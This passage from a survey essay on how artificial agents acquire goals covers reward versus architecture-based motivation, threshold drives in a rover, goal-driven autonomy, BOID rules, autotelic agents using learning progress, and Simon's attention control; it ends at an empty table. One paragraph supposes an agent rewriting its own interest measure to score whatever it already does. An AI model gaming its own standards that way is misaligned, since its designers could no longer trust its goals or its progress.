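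1. An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but there are often many places to draw the boundary. A person feeling her way with a stick can be an agent with or without the stick.
2. An agent must be the source of its actions. Whether a causal model shows this depends on the variables in it, and one choice of variables may reveal an agent where another does not.
3. An agent must have a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to aim at 20°. Saying which goals are meaningful takes a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
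4. An agent must adapt. A fixed rule that maps each input to an output is adaptive if every change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Once the boundary is set, agency means meeting all three of the other conditions. Each of these conditions depends on a choice, so agency does too.

The third premise has mathematical support from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every way of behaving earns the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. Observation alone can therefore never rule out that a system's rewards are all zero.

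Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. The argument supports a modest conclusion better than a strong one. Anyone who judges whether something is an agent does rely on a boundary and on some idea of what counts as a goal. But Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary. Their examples do not establish that, and some choices predict a system's behaviour much better than others. The verdict also need not change from frame to frame. A dog, for example, may well be an agent on every choice that a biologist would take seriously.

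### Evidence about where a goal came from

Someone who favours an architectural account can reply that behaviour is only part of the evidence, because two systems can behave alike but differ in where their goals originate. For example, two household robots might both summon help when their owner collapses. One does so because a remote operator sees the collapse and sends the command, while the other has a motivator generator that detects the collapse and creates the goal. An observer could not tell the rescues apart, but an engineer could cut the radio link and see which robot still calls for help. She could also read the second robot's records to find out when the goal appeared and what triggered it. Abel and colleagues leave room for this kind of test, since they say that behaviour fails to determine reward "without intervention".

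Luck and colleagues suggest another test. If an agent responds differently to the same external situation, something inside it must have changed, and they attribute the difference to its motivations. They are right that an internal state must have changed, but that state need not be a motivation. Many thermostats switch the heating on at 19° and off at 21°, so at 20° the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. To identify a motivation, an experimenter would have to show that the internal state works like an evaluation, for example that raising the factory robot's "hunger" makes it seek power by any available route.

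We cannot inspect people's goals directly, but Castelfranchi's definition of adoption suggests a test of whether someone holds a goal only because another person wants it. Suppose two soldiers hold a bridge under orders and behave identically until the general cancels the order. A soldier who held the bridge only because the general wanted it held now has no reason to stay. If the other soldier's family lives in the village behind the bridge, he may stay anyway. His staying would be evidence that the goal was also his own, but not proof, since he might stay because he distrusts the message.

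These tests still require a decision about what counts as part of the agent. If the first robot includes its remote operator, its goal came from inside. Beaudoin and Sloman made such a decision when they treated the nannies as part of the nursemaid. If they had excluded the nannies, a nanny's signal would come from outside, but it would still only report that a baby is near a ditch, and the nursemaid would still have to turn that report into a goal. The order "rescue that baby", by contrast, is already formulated as a goal when it arrives, which is how Covrigaru and Lindsay define a goal from outside.

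## Where top-level goals come from

Planning alone cannot turn a nanny's report into a top-level goal. A means-end planner is given a description of the present state, a list of possible actions and a goal. It searches for an action that would achieve the goal, treats any unmet precondition of that action as a subgoal, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. Every goal it adds is a means to the goal it was given, and if it was given none, an empty plan is already a complete solution.

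Derived goals can look spontaneous. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, describe a traveller who unpacks and finds that she has forgotten her toothpaste. Later she passes a drugstore and decides on the spot to buy some. Nobody suggested it, but the goal depends on her wish to brush her teeth at bedtime, which she has had since childhood. Planning can explain how that wish led to this goal, but not why she has the wish.

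A designer could give the planner one very general goal, such as being useful, and let it derive the rest. That goal would itself need an explanation, and the agent would have only one top-level goal, whereas Beaudoin and Sloman hold that people have several independent ones.

### Motives without rewards

Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, contrasts two sources of motives. Motivation is reward-based if an agent acquires a motive because it expects a benefit from acting on it, or because similar actions have brought benefits before. It is architecture-based if a mechanism in the agent creates the motive under certain conditions and reward plays no part. His argument that evolution could produce architecture-based motivation has four steps:

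1. A mechanism can create a motive without predicting any benefit. It only has to detect a condition and respond, much as a knee jerks when a doctor taps it. The response in this case is a new motive, which the agent can still postpone, plan for or reject.
2. Animals can inherit such mechanisms, and individuals can differ in which ones they have.
3. Natural selection favours a mechanism if acting on its motives helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce. Those animals did not have to know about the benefit or enjoy the activity.
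4. Selection can therefore favour a mechanism that gives an animal a motive even though the animal neither expects nor receives a reward for acting on it.

A kitten might stalk a ball of wool before it has ever caught anything to eat. The practice may make it a better hunter months later, but the kitten cannot foresee that. The benefit explains why kittens have the mechanism that makes them stalk, but it isn't something the kitten wants.

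Kittens may well enjoy stalking, and someone might reply that this enjoyment is the reward. But the argument only requires that a kitten could form the goal without enjoyment. To show that enjoyment produces the goal, an experimenter would have to block the enjoyment and find that kittens stopped trying to stalk. Someone might also reply that achieving a goal is always a reward in itself, but that makes every motive reward-based by definition, so we can no longer use the theory to predict which motives an agent will form.

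An animal that learns from reward can give up an activity that is no longer rewarded, while a fixed mechanism keeps producing the same motive. We might therefore expect built-in motives mainly where the benefit comes too late for an animal to connect it with what it did, as with the kitten's practice. Sloman's argument leaves out this advantage of reward. It shows that architecture-based motivation is possible, but how many human motives arise this way is an empirical question.

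### Maximising a single total

Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, built an agent on the opposite principle. ME ("Motivated Explorer") operates in a small simulated world of places and roads. It searches forward through sequences of actions that it believes possible and adds up the rewards it expects from each. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Drinking is worth four times its current thirst, and answering a user's yes-or-no question is worth 10. If ME looked only one step ahead, it would answer the question at a thirst of 2, when drinking is worth 8, but drink at a thirst of 3, when it is worth 12.

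Liu and Schubert say that such an agent does not pursue goals "for their own sake" but for what they add to its long-term total reward. On this account, ME has one top-level goal, a high total, and its other goals derive from that one. One could also say that ME has several top-level goals, such as drinking and answering questions, and uses the total only to compare them. Either way, ME did not choose what to find rewarding, because the user writes the functions that assign the values.

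*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends the principle to intelligence in general. They hypothesise that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all serve the maximisation of reward, and that an agent trying to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could learn them by trial and error. In one of their examples, a squirrel that acts to eat as much as possible would need many different abilities to do so well.

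Their thesis is related to an older one about goals, the *reward hypothesis* of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time:

E[*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> + …]

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between histories, and work out when some reward function would rank them the same way. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*. Its preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Any option, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its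 probability is small enough.

The remaining condition concerns time. Let *t* be a single step, and let *A* and *B* be two ways for things to continue. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

- heads, *t* and then *A*; tails, *B*
- heads, *t* and then *B*; tails, *A*

If *t* earns a reward *r*, and the continuations are worth *a* and *b*, each toss has an expected value of ½(*r* + *a* + *b*). Suppose *t* is drinking a cup of coffee, *A* is going to bed and *B* is working. A person who likes coffee before work but not before bed will prefer the second toss, which violates the condition. A designer can fix this by including caffeine in the description of the situation, because going to bed after coffee and going to bed without it then count as different continuations.

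The other conditions are harder to get around. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward function can only express goals that the agent can compare and measure on a common scale. Someone who cannot rank her health against her friendships does not meet the requirement that any two options be comparable. Another requirement is that every option can be outweighed, which rules out the committee member who will not accept any amount of unjustified discrimination for other benefits. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, also disputes that a single number is generally enough for an agent with several objectives.

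### Does reward produce the goals?

If a kitten's preferences meet all these conditions, some reward function ranks its possible lives exactly as the kitten would. The kitten need not receive that reward, nor need its goal of stalking wool have come from a reward. Bowling and colleagues say that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". An agent with Sloman's built-in motives could maximise reward implicitly without having a reward signal.

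Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use it both for maximising total reward and for particular accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. To explain why an agent wants to grasp the spoon, a theory has to identify what produced that goal. Finding a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour is not enough, especially since a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour.

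The substantive dispute is therefore about causes, and changing the reward is one way to test it. Liu and Schubert did this with ME by raising the rewards for one consumption goal and for the actions and states leading to it, and setting most other rewards to zero. ME then pursued that goal doggedly, missed other opportunities and did much worse overall. Reward clearly determines what ME pursues. In an agent with architecture-based motivation, there may be no reward to change, so an engineer would have to disable the motivator generator instead.

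"Reward is enough" claims that reward is sufficient for intelligence, while Sloman denies that it is necessary for motivation, and they could both be right. Sloman's argument conflicts only with the stronger claim that reward produces every goal, which neither the squirrel nor the formal results establish. An animal must find some things rewarding before it can learn from reward, so even a purely reward-based agent depends on something in its architecture that reward did not produce.

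### Drives that cross a threshold

One of the simplest ways to build a motivator generator is to have it monitor a variable. Alexandra Coddington (2006), in *Motivations for MADbot*, did this for a robot in a Mars rover scenario. Each of the robot's motivations monitors an aspect of its condition, such as battery charge or the distance travelled since it last checked its position. When the value crosses a threshold, the motivation creates a goal, and a planner incorporates it into the current plan.

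In Coddington's example, a science team asks for pictures of two sites. The rover begins with 100 units of charge and creates a goal of recharging when the charge falls below 40. It also creates a goal of taking a panoramic picture when more than 100 units of time have passed since the last one. Her figures give the following sequence:

| Stage | Time since last panorama | Battery | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
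| Start at waypoint 1 | 0 | 100 | None |
| First requested picture taken at waypoint 4 | 116 | 56 | Take a panorama |
| Panorama taken | 0 | 51 | None |
| Camera calibrated, drive to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | None |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 60 | 30 | Recharge |

Nobody asked for the panorama or the recharging, and the planner does not represent either goal as a step towards the second requested picture. Both are top-level goals in the program. Coddington had reasons for including them, but the rover does not derive the goals from her reasons.

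The example also exposes a weakness that she does not discuss. The rover reaches the recharge point at waypoint 5 with exactly 40 units of charge, which is not below the threshold, so it drives on. At waypoint 3 it discovers that it needs to recharge. Waypoint 3 is also where it checks its position, but it has travelled only 58 units since the last check, and the threshold is 60. As soon as it drives back to the charger, it will acquire the goal of returning to waypoint 3.

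Wassel and Thomason make the related objection that a robot that recharges only below 50 per cent has no reason to recharge at 90 per cent, even when idle beside a charger. They suggest that more charge should be desirable whenever the battery is not full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. An idle robot would then top up its battery, while a busy one would wait. This could have made the rover recharge at waypoint 5.

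Coddington was instead concerned that the rover could run flat before it recharged, because her planner did not track battery charge and often put a new goal at the end of the plan. She therefore tried building the limits into the planner, so that it would only consider plans that kept every value within bounds. Of the three planners she tested with all four limits, only one found a plan, and that plan included unnecessary actions.

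In this version, recharging is a derived goal, because the planner includes it only to make other actions possible. Once the science team's goals run out, the rover has nothing to do. The version with thresholds has the same needs, but its motivator generator lets it continue to take panoramas, recharge and send data to the lander without an assigned goal. Coddington proposed combining the two, with the planner managing battery charge and position while separate motivations created the less critical goals.

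### Goals prompted by surprise

Threshold drives respond only to quantities that a designer thought to measure. In *goal-driven autonomy*, the agent instead predicts the effects of its actions and compares them with what happens. If they differ, the agent looks for an explanation and uses it to form a new goal. The method belongs to the field of goal reasoning, which Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) define in *Goal Reasoning* as an agent's ability to reason about, formulate, select and manage its goals.

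In the same volume, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a similar design for a simulated car. The car starts to turn a corner, hits ice and does not change direction as expected. Without the part of the program that responds to surprises, it turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. With that part switched on, it suspends the goal of following its route and gives priority to regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction of the skid and brakes, missing the turn but stopping safely beyond the ice, and works out a new route. It also compares this failure with occasions when it kept control and identifies ice as the difference, so the next time it drives around the ice.

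The car already had the safety goals, and the surprise only made them a priority. The car explained the surprise afterwards, and the explanation changed its knowledge of road hazards. In full goal-driven autonomy, the explanation would help to determine the new goal. For example, a skid might be due to ice or to broken brakes, and only broken brakes would need a repair.

Even a correct explanation does not produce a goal by itself. An autonomous car could believe that its brakes have failed without being disposed to act on that belief. Something must connect the belief to an evaluation, such as a rule that failed brakes are bad and need repair. Goal-driven autonomy is a good way for an agent to discover when it may need a goal, but the agent still needs a source of values.

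### Desires, obligations and priorities

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, represents some of those values as rules. It is named for its four components, beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*". The agent starts with its observations and applies the rules in order of priority, skipping any whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted. An accepted conclusion can satisfy the condition of another rule. When no further rule applies, the agent takes its goals from what it has accepted.

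Suppose a household robot observes that the carpet is dusty and its owner is asleep. It has two desires and an obligation:

- Desire: if the carpet is dusty, vacuum it now.
- Desire: if the carpet is dusty and vacuuming now is ruled out, sweep it.
- Obligation: if the owner is asleep, do not vacuum now.

Given the same observations, a robot that gives priority to obligations rules out vacuuming, skips the first desire and forms the goal of sweeping. A robot that gives priority to desires forms the goal of vacuuming and skips the obligation. Broersen and colleagues call the first kind of agent social and the second selfish.

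Wassel and Thomason use a similar system of prioritized rules and identify a limitation in it. A dieter who is equally drawn to a slice of cheesecake and to her diet might sensibly choose a low-calorie dessert. Their rules can select the cheesecake or the diet, but not the compromise, because none of her desires is for a low-calorie dessert.

In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011), the roboticist Nick Hawes asks how a system represents its needs, how it generates particular goals from them, and how it selects the goals to act on. The designs differ on all three points:

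| Design | Representation of needs | What generates a goal | How the agent selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coddington's rover | Numbers with thresholds | A number crosses its threshold | Left for later work |
| Bobrow and colleagues' car | Stored goals for safety and travel | A failed prediction reactivates a stored goal | Safety comes first until control returns |
| BOID | Rules for desires and obligations | The condition of a rule holds | Order of priority among rules |
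| Liu and Schubert's ME | Reward values for actions and states | A search finds a rewarding course of action | Highest expected total |

### A household robot on an island

Ursula Addison's *la VIDA* (2024) describes a case that tests all of these designs. Alfred, a household robot, is separated from its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island. Its battery is full and everything works, but there are no floors to vacuum or clothes to wash. The question is what Alfred should do when none of its assigned goals applies.

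With threshold drives for battery charge and dust, Alfred would do nothing until its battery ran down. With a drive like the rover's interest in panoramas, it would soon start surveying the island. Goal-driven autonomy would be better at recognising the problem. Alfred might correctly infer that it is lost, since almost everything it expected to find at home is missing, but it would still need a rule that being lost is a reason to act, for example by looking for its family. With BOID, Alfred would form a goal if it had an obligation to report its position whenever it lost contact with its family, but not if all its rules were about carpets and laundry. With ME, it would search for rewarding actions, but if every action within its reach had a value of zero, it would have no reason to prefer one to another.

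Addison's own solution gives Alfred a personality, a set of values and a record of how its earlier goals turned out. A hand-written rule links Alfred's role as a housekeeper to a drive to maintain order. Alfred uses this information to rank a library of stored goals. One step is called "formulation", but Addison explains that it identifies the next best goal in the library and does not make new ones.

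Addison compared a version of the robot without the motivation system in the family home with a motivated version on the island, running each 100 times. At home the robot could clean, maintain itself and recharge, and on the island it could also cook, farm and explore. The motivated version generally achieved goals of higher total utility, but Addison had assigned the utilities by hand, and the island robot could have scored higher because its additional goals were worth more. It also kept the three household goals, so the experiment did not test what happens when every old goal has become useless. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests repeating the experiment with many randomly generated starting values. To isolate the effect of motivation, she would also have to put both versions on the island with the same goals.

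How Alfred fares depends more on how general its motivators are than on which design it uses. A drive to keep the kitchen floor clean is useless on a beach, but a drive to learn about unfamiliar places or to find people who need help would give it something to do almost anywhere. Such a drive would produce goals its designers had never listed, such as finding fresh water for another castaway, if Alfred could recognise thirst as a need. But unless Alfred can also learn new kinds of motivator, it will remain indifferent to anything its existing ones do not cover.

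## Systems that learn to set their own goals

Researchers in developmental robotics, which models machines on infant development, have built agents around a drive to learn, like the one that could keep Alfred busy on its island. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent represents possible goals, picks one, pursues it and scores its own attempt.

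An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a single reward function, which a designer writes. An autotelic agent has one for every goal it can represent. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair

*g* = (*z*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>g</sub>)

where *z*<sub>g</sub> is a compact code for the goal, such as a target position or a sentence, and *R*<sub>g</sub> is a function that measures progress towards it. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the present situation and the code for a goal and returns the next action. In the same kitchen, the same policy will reach for the tap if the goal is a full kettle and for the fridge if the goal is a glass of milk.

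This pair contains much less than Beaudoin's record of a goal. It has content and a test of success, but no fields for importance, urgency or insistence. Many autotelic agents use one number instead, an estimate of how interesting a goal is to practise.

### How the agent practises

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a loop that the agent repeats for as long as it explores:

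1. Observe the situation, such as where the objects are.
2. Choose a goal, favouring those with a high estimated interest.
3. Use past experience to find the movement most likely to achieve it, with some random variation.
4. Carry out the movement and record the outcome.
5. Score the outcome against the goal.
6. Compare the score with earlier ones, and update the goal's interest and the stock of experience.

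The agent can also score the same outcome against goals it was not pursuing. Suppose a robot tries to push a ball one unit to the right but pushes it one unit to the left. In a simple example from Forestier and colleagues, the score is

*R* = *e*<sup>−‖*d*<sub>goal</sub> − *d*‖²</sup>

where *d*<sub>goal</sub> is the intended movement of the ball and *d* is the actual one. The attempt scores *e*<sup>−4</sup>, or about 0.02, for the goal of moving the ball right. For the goal of moving it left it scores a perfect 1, so the robot has learned something useful by failing.

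Forestier and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid torso with one working arm, placed in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a second robot that could hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed controlled a ring of lights, and the ball set off a sound when it touched the edge of its arena. The torso also received the positions of objects it could not affect, including two that moved at random. The researchers did not specify which objects it could control, or that a joystick was a tool. It still learned increasingly complex skills, including using one object to move another. Practising many kinds of goal could also teach a complex skill more efficiently than practising that skill alone.

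### Learning progress

An agent that practises goals at random may waste most of its time on goals that are too easy or impossible. A common remedy is to choose by *learning progress*, which makes a goal interesting to the extent that the agent's success on it has recently changed:

interest(*g*) = |*C*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) − *C*<sub>earlier</sub>(*g*)|

Here *C* is the estimated probability of success. Researchers first used the idea in the 1990s to reward improvement in an agent's predictions, and since 2007 they have also applied it to skills.

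Suppose a household robot has three possible goals and chooses among them using the scheme in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025). Early in training, it chooses at random. Later, it chooses at random one time in five, and otherwise the probability of choosing each goal is proportional to the robot's learning progress on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Present success | Interest | Probability of choice |
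|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a sock (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1/15 |
| Fold a shirt (improving) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 13/15 |
| Lift the piano (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |

The formula uses the absolute change so that the robot also returns to skills it is losing. If its success with socks fell from 0.95 to 0.75 while the figures for shirts stayed as in the table, both goals would have an interest of 0.20. The robot would then choose each with probability 7/15.

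Some designs favour goals of intermediate difficulty instead. That rule would also select the shirt, but it would keep selecting a goal such as making a tossed coin land heads, because the robot would succeed half the time however long it practised. A rule based on learning progress would avoid this, because progress on the coin would stay close to zero.

Learning progress can't distinguish a goal that the robot has never achieved but could soon learn from one it can't learn at all, because both show no successes and no change. The robot can discover the difference only through its random choices.

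### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

To measure its progress directly, an agent has to attempt each goal repeatedly, which is impractical with thousands of goals. Gaven and colleagues used a language model to estimate progress instead. They trained one copy of a small model (248 million parameters) to choose actions. They trained a second copy on recent successes and failures to predict the agent's chance of achieving any goal expressed in words. Learning progress is the difference between the second copy's current prediction and that of an earlier version. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for similar ones.

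Their test world, Little-Zoo, is a text environment where the agent picks up objects and grows plants, herbivores and carnivores. Whether a goal is possible depends on the objects present. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion if there is no water, because it needs water to obtain plants. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 per cent were impossible, and only about 25 (0.1 per cent) involved growing a carnivore.

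Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. With MAGELLAN, the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of achievable goal. It did not reach that rate when it chose goals at random or tracked its progress on each goal separately. An agent that used groups of similar goals drawn up by the experimenters learned faster than the MAGELLAN agent, but it had a large advantage because the experimenters had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily discard.

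MAGELLAN could also predict success on goals that the agent had never practised. Its average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for separate records and 0.09 for the expert groups. Its error on carnivore goals was higher, at 0.30. This ability to predict success helped when the experimenters replaced every goal during training, because an agent that was already learning to grow carnivores could continue with the new carnivore goals. But when the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from and gave no advantage.

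Predicting one's own competence is a small part of meta-management, and here it directly affects what the agent does next. But Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to real-world settings, because they used small models in a controlled environment. *HERAKLES* (2025) has since adapted MAGELLAN to select goals for another language-model agent.

Even a perfect estimate of learning progress would not always identify the best goal to practise. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, show that the goal with the most expected progress is the best choice when all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how much the agent can learn later. A household robot that learned to open drawers would violate the last condition, because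 it could then practise with whatever was inside.

Pappalardo and colleagues therefore had a language model judge, before training began, which goals would help with which others. Leaving out some normalisation, they score each goal as

progress × (importance + *α* × later benefits)

where *α* sets the weight of the later benefits. Suppose folding shirts and opening drawers each have an importance of 1, and *α* is also 1. Folding, with a progress of 0.2 and no later benefits, scores 0.2. Opening drawers, with a progress of 0.1 and later benefits of 2, scores 0.3, so the robot practises that. The language model also helps to estimate whether the agent is ready to make progress on a goal it has never achieved, which addresses the weakness that the piano exposed.

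In tests on 256 goals in Craftax, a simulated game world, the method helped most when the agent was meant to learn one particular goal. This included some goals on which selection by learning progress achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to learn all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as building blocks.

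### The games people invent

The agents in these experiments choose from goals that researchers have defined, whereas people often invent their own. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To study how people invent goals, they showed participants a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to propose a single-player game with a way of keeping score. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that takes a record of the player's actions and returns a score. Each program serves as *R*<sub>g</sub> in the definition from Colas and colleagues.

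Davidson and colleagues found both reuse and originality in the programs. Of 126 distinct structures, the five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while exactly half appeared only once. In one of the more unusual games, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. People also relied on common sense about objects. They usually threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

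Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It learned what makes a game human-like by comparing the real games with corrupted versions, and it searched for new ones by repeatedly changing and recombining programs. A hundred people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. When a generated game was of the same broad type as a human one, their ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters found generated games of types that no participant had proposed less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play than real games. Some combined sensible parts, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks, that did not form a coherent game.

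Because the experimenters asked people to invent games, their study is evidence of how people construct the content of a goal, but not of what makes them want to pursue one. The model never plays the games it invents, so they are descriptions of goals and not motivators. The agent with MAGELLAN, by contrast, pursues goals but does not invent them.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose goals. People explored gradually, and their choices differed from person to person. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and instances of the same model varied little. Molinaro and colleagues add that the findings have yet to be confirmed in applied settings.

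### Is every goal a means to learning?

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have defined all the possible goals and the functions that score them. Engineers had defined both in 12 of the 27 systems they classified, and only six systems learned both for themselves. Whether a system is autotelic also depends on what counts as part of the agent. The game-playing system Agent57 automatically chooses how to balance two kinds of reward at the start of each training episode. Its designers presented this mechanism as independent of the agent, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic if the mechanism counts as part of it.

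Choosing from someone else's list can still be a real choice, as ordering from a menu is. But if the household robot practises folding shirts because its success rate has been changing, folding looks like a means to learning, which is the top-level goal. Colas and colleagues come close to this view when they describe selection by learning progress as "a form of learning goal".

The robot's later behaviour supports this interpretation. Once it can fold shirts reliably, its learning progress falls to zero and it returns to the task only at random. A person who wanted folded shirts would keep folding them and be pleased that the job had become easy. On Alfred's island, such a robot might practise fetching water for a thirsty castaway and stop once it had mastered the skill.

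A defender could reply that the robot has no goal of learning. During an attempt, its policy has only the goal of folding the shirt, and learning progress is just a number in the mechanism that selects goals. On this view, the robot is like Sloman's kitten, which stalks a ball of wool without wanting to learn.

This defence would work for a mechanism that only responded to a change in success. But Forestier and colleagues describe selection mechanisms that try to maximise future learning progress, so they choose a goal for its expected benefit. The method of Pappalardo and colleagues goes further, since it can select the drawers because of what opening them will make possible. These agents are therefore best described as setting their own derived goals to serve one top-level aim that their designers gave them. Covrigaru and Lindsay require several top-level goals, which these agents lack.

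A larger goal space would not change this. IMAGINE, a system in the survey by Colas and colleagues, finds templates in the sentences that describe known goals and recombines them. From "grasp the cup" and "grow the fern", an agent could form the goals "grasp the fern" and "grow the cup", the second of which is impossible. The new goals could surprise the agent's designers, but if the agent still selected goals by learning progress, it would pursue them for the same reason as the old ones. The language-model agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) invented sports and monuments without a fixed list of goals or a formula for interest, but designers can still influence such agents' choices through instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) states more generally that an agent's self-set goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt".

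Changing the measure of interest would matter more, because it would change what the agent treats as worth doing. Designers can already choose from several measures. A measure of novelty would direct the robot to the goals it has tried least, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress only after the agent has had a chance to adapt to each goal.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), the system searches for a better measure of how interesting a new piece of mathematics is by trying out different scoring programs. It judges these programs by a fixed external reward, so the designers still set the standard, but now for the scoring programs rather than for the mathematics directly. *Hyperagents* (2026) similarly aims to build systems that improve "the mechanisms by which novelty and progress are produced".

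If the agent could change every standard, it might adopt a measure of interest that gave the highest possible score to whatever it already did, and it would have no standard by which to judge this a mistake. An agent with several top-level motivators could use some of them to judge changes to the others. If Alfred also cared about people's welfare, it could reject a new measure of interest because following it would leave the castaway thirsty.

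## Limited resources and the control of attention

An agent with many motivators can acquire goals faster than it can think about them, let alone achieve them. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) worked out what such an agent needs. He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who objected that almost all human activity serves several motives at once, while computer programs did not work this way. Simon agreed that most programs had a single top-level goal.

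Simon assumed that the human nervous system is basically serial, meaning that it does only a few things at a time. He estimated that its processes affect about seven familiar items in memory, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second. Part of his evidence was the narrowness of attention. He also argued that parallel processes are hard to coordinate. If two processes use each other's results, each has to track how recent those results are, and the more they interact, the more they need a mechanism to synchronise them. That mechanism must itself work serially. People can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only because something synchronises the two movements.

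If Simon is right about coordination, limited hardware is not the only reason for serial control. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reaches a similar view from work in a simulated environment. It argues that for a complex agent, staying responsive to everything may not be worth the extra difficulty of choosing what to do.

### Finishing and interrupting

A serial agent needs ways to stop working on one goal so that it can turn to the next. Simon names four. For example, a woman looking for a flat may stop because she has found exactly what she wanted (aspiration achievement), because she has found one that is good enough (satisficing), because a month has passed and she takes the best so far (impatience), or because she has tried every agency and failed (discouragement).

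Such rules let the agent queue its goals. Simon notes that a queue works only if the goals together take up a small part of the agent's time and each arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before starvation, and how long before depends on how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more. One course of action can also meet several criteria at once. When a gentleman dresses for dinner and eats his roast beef with a knife and fork, Simon sees no need to single out satisfying his hunger as "the goal".

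A queue fails when a new goal cannot wait, so Simon adds an interrupt system. While the main work goes on, this system must check almost continuously for conditions that justify an interruption and be able to set the main work aside, either for good or until the emergency is over. Triggers include sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as thirst, and associations in memory, as when a thought makes someone anxious.

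How much control over attention an agent needs depends on its environment. Simon says a leisurely queue would be adequate in a benign environment. His case for interruption depends on the possibility that events will suddenly require a response by a certain time.

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish internal limits on what an agent can think about from external limits on what it can do, such as being in only one place at a time. External limits force the agent to choose between incompatible goals, while internal limits force it to decide which goals to think about first, a task Beaudoin and Sloman call deliberation scheduling. In the nursery, another nanny would ease the external limits, and a faster processor for the nursemaid would ease the internal ones. Slow thinking also makes the external limits worse, because the babies keep moving while the nursemaid thinks.

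### The attention filter

The attention filter, which protects management from needless interruption, works in four steps:

1. A motivator generator detects a condition and creates a goal, whatever management is doing at the time.
2. A simple rule estimates the goal's importance and urgency. The result is its insistence.
3. The filter compares the insistence with a threshold, which is higher when management is working on something important and urgent.
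4. If the insistence is high enough, the goal interrupts management, which can then assess it properly. Otherwise management does not consider the goal, though a later event may reactivate it.

The rule in step 2 has to be crude, because an accurate estimate would use the capacity that the filter protects. Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a perfect filter.

The nursery shows how a filter can go wrong. Beaudoin and Sloman specify that a report of a baby near a ditch becomes stronger as the distance shrinks, and that a report of a low battery becomes stronger as the charge falls. The numbers that follow are invented. The insistence of a ditch report is 12 divided by the distance in metres, and that of a battery report is 20 divided by the percentage of charge left. A nanny needs five seconds to reach a baby. The nursemaid is working out how to relieve overcrowding, with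 a threshold of 3, when these reports arrive:

| Report | Insistence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
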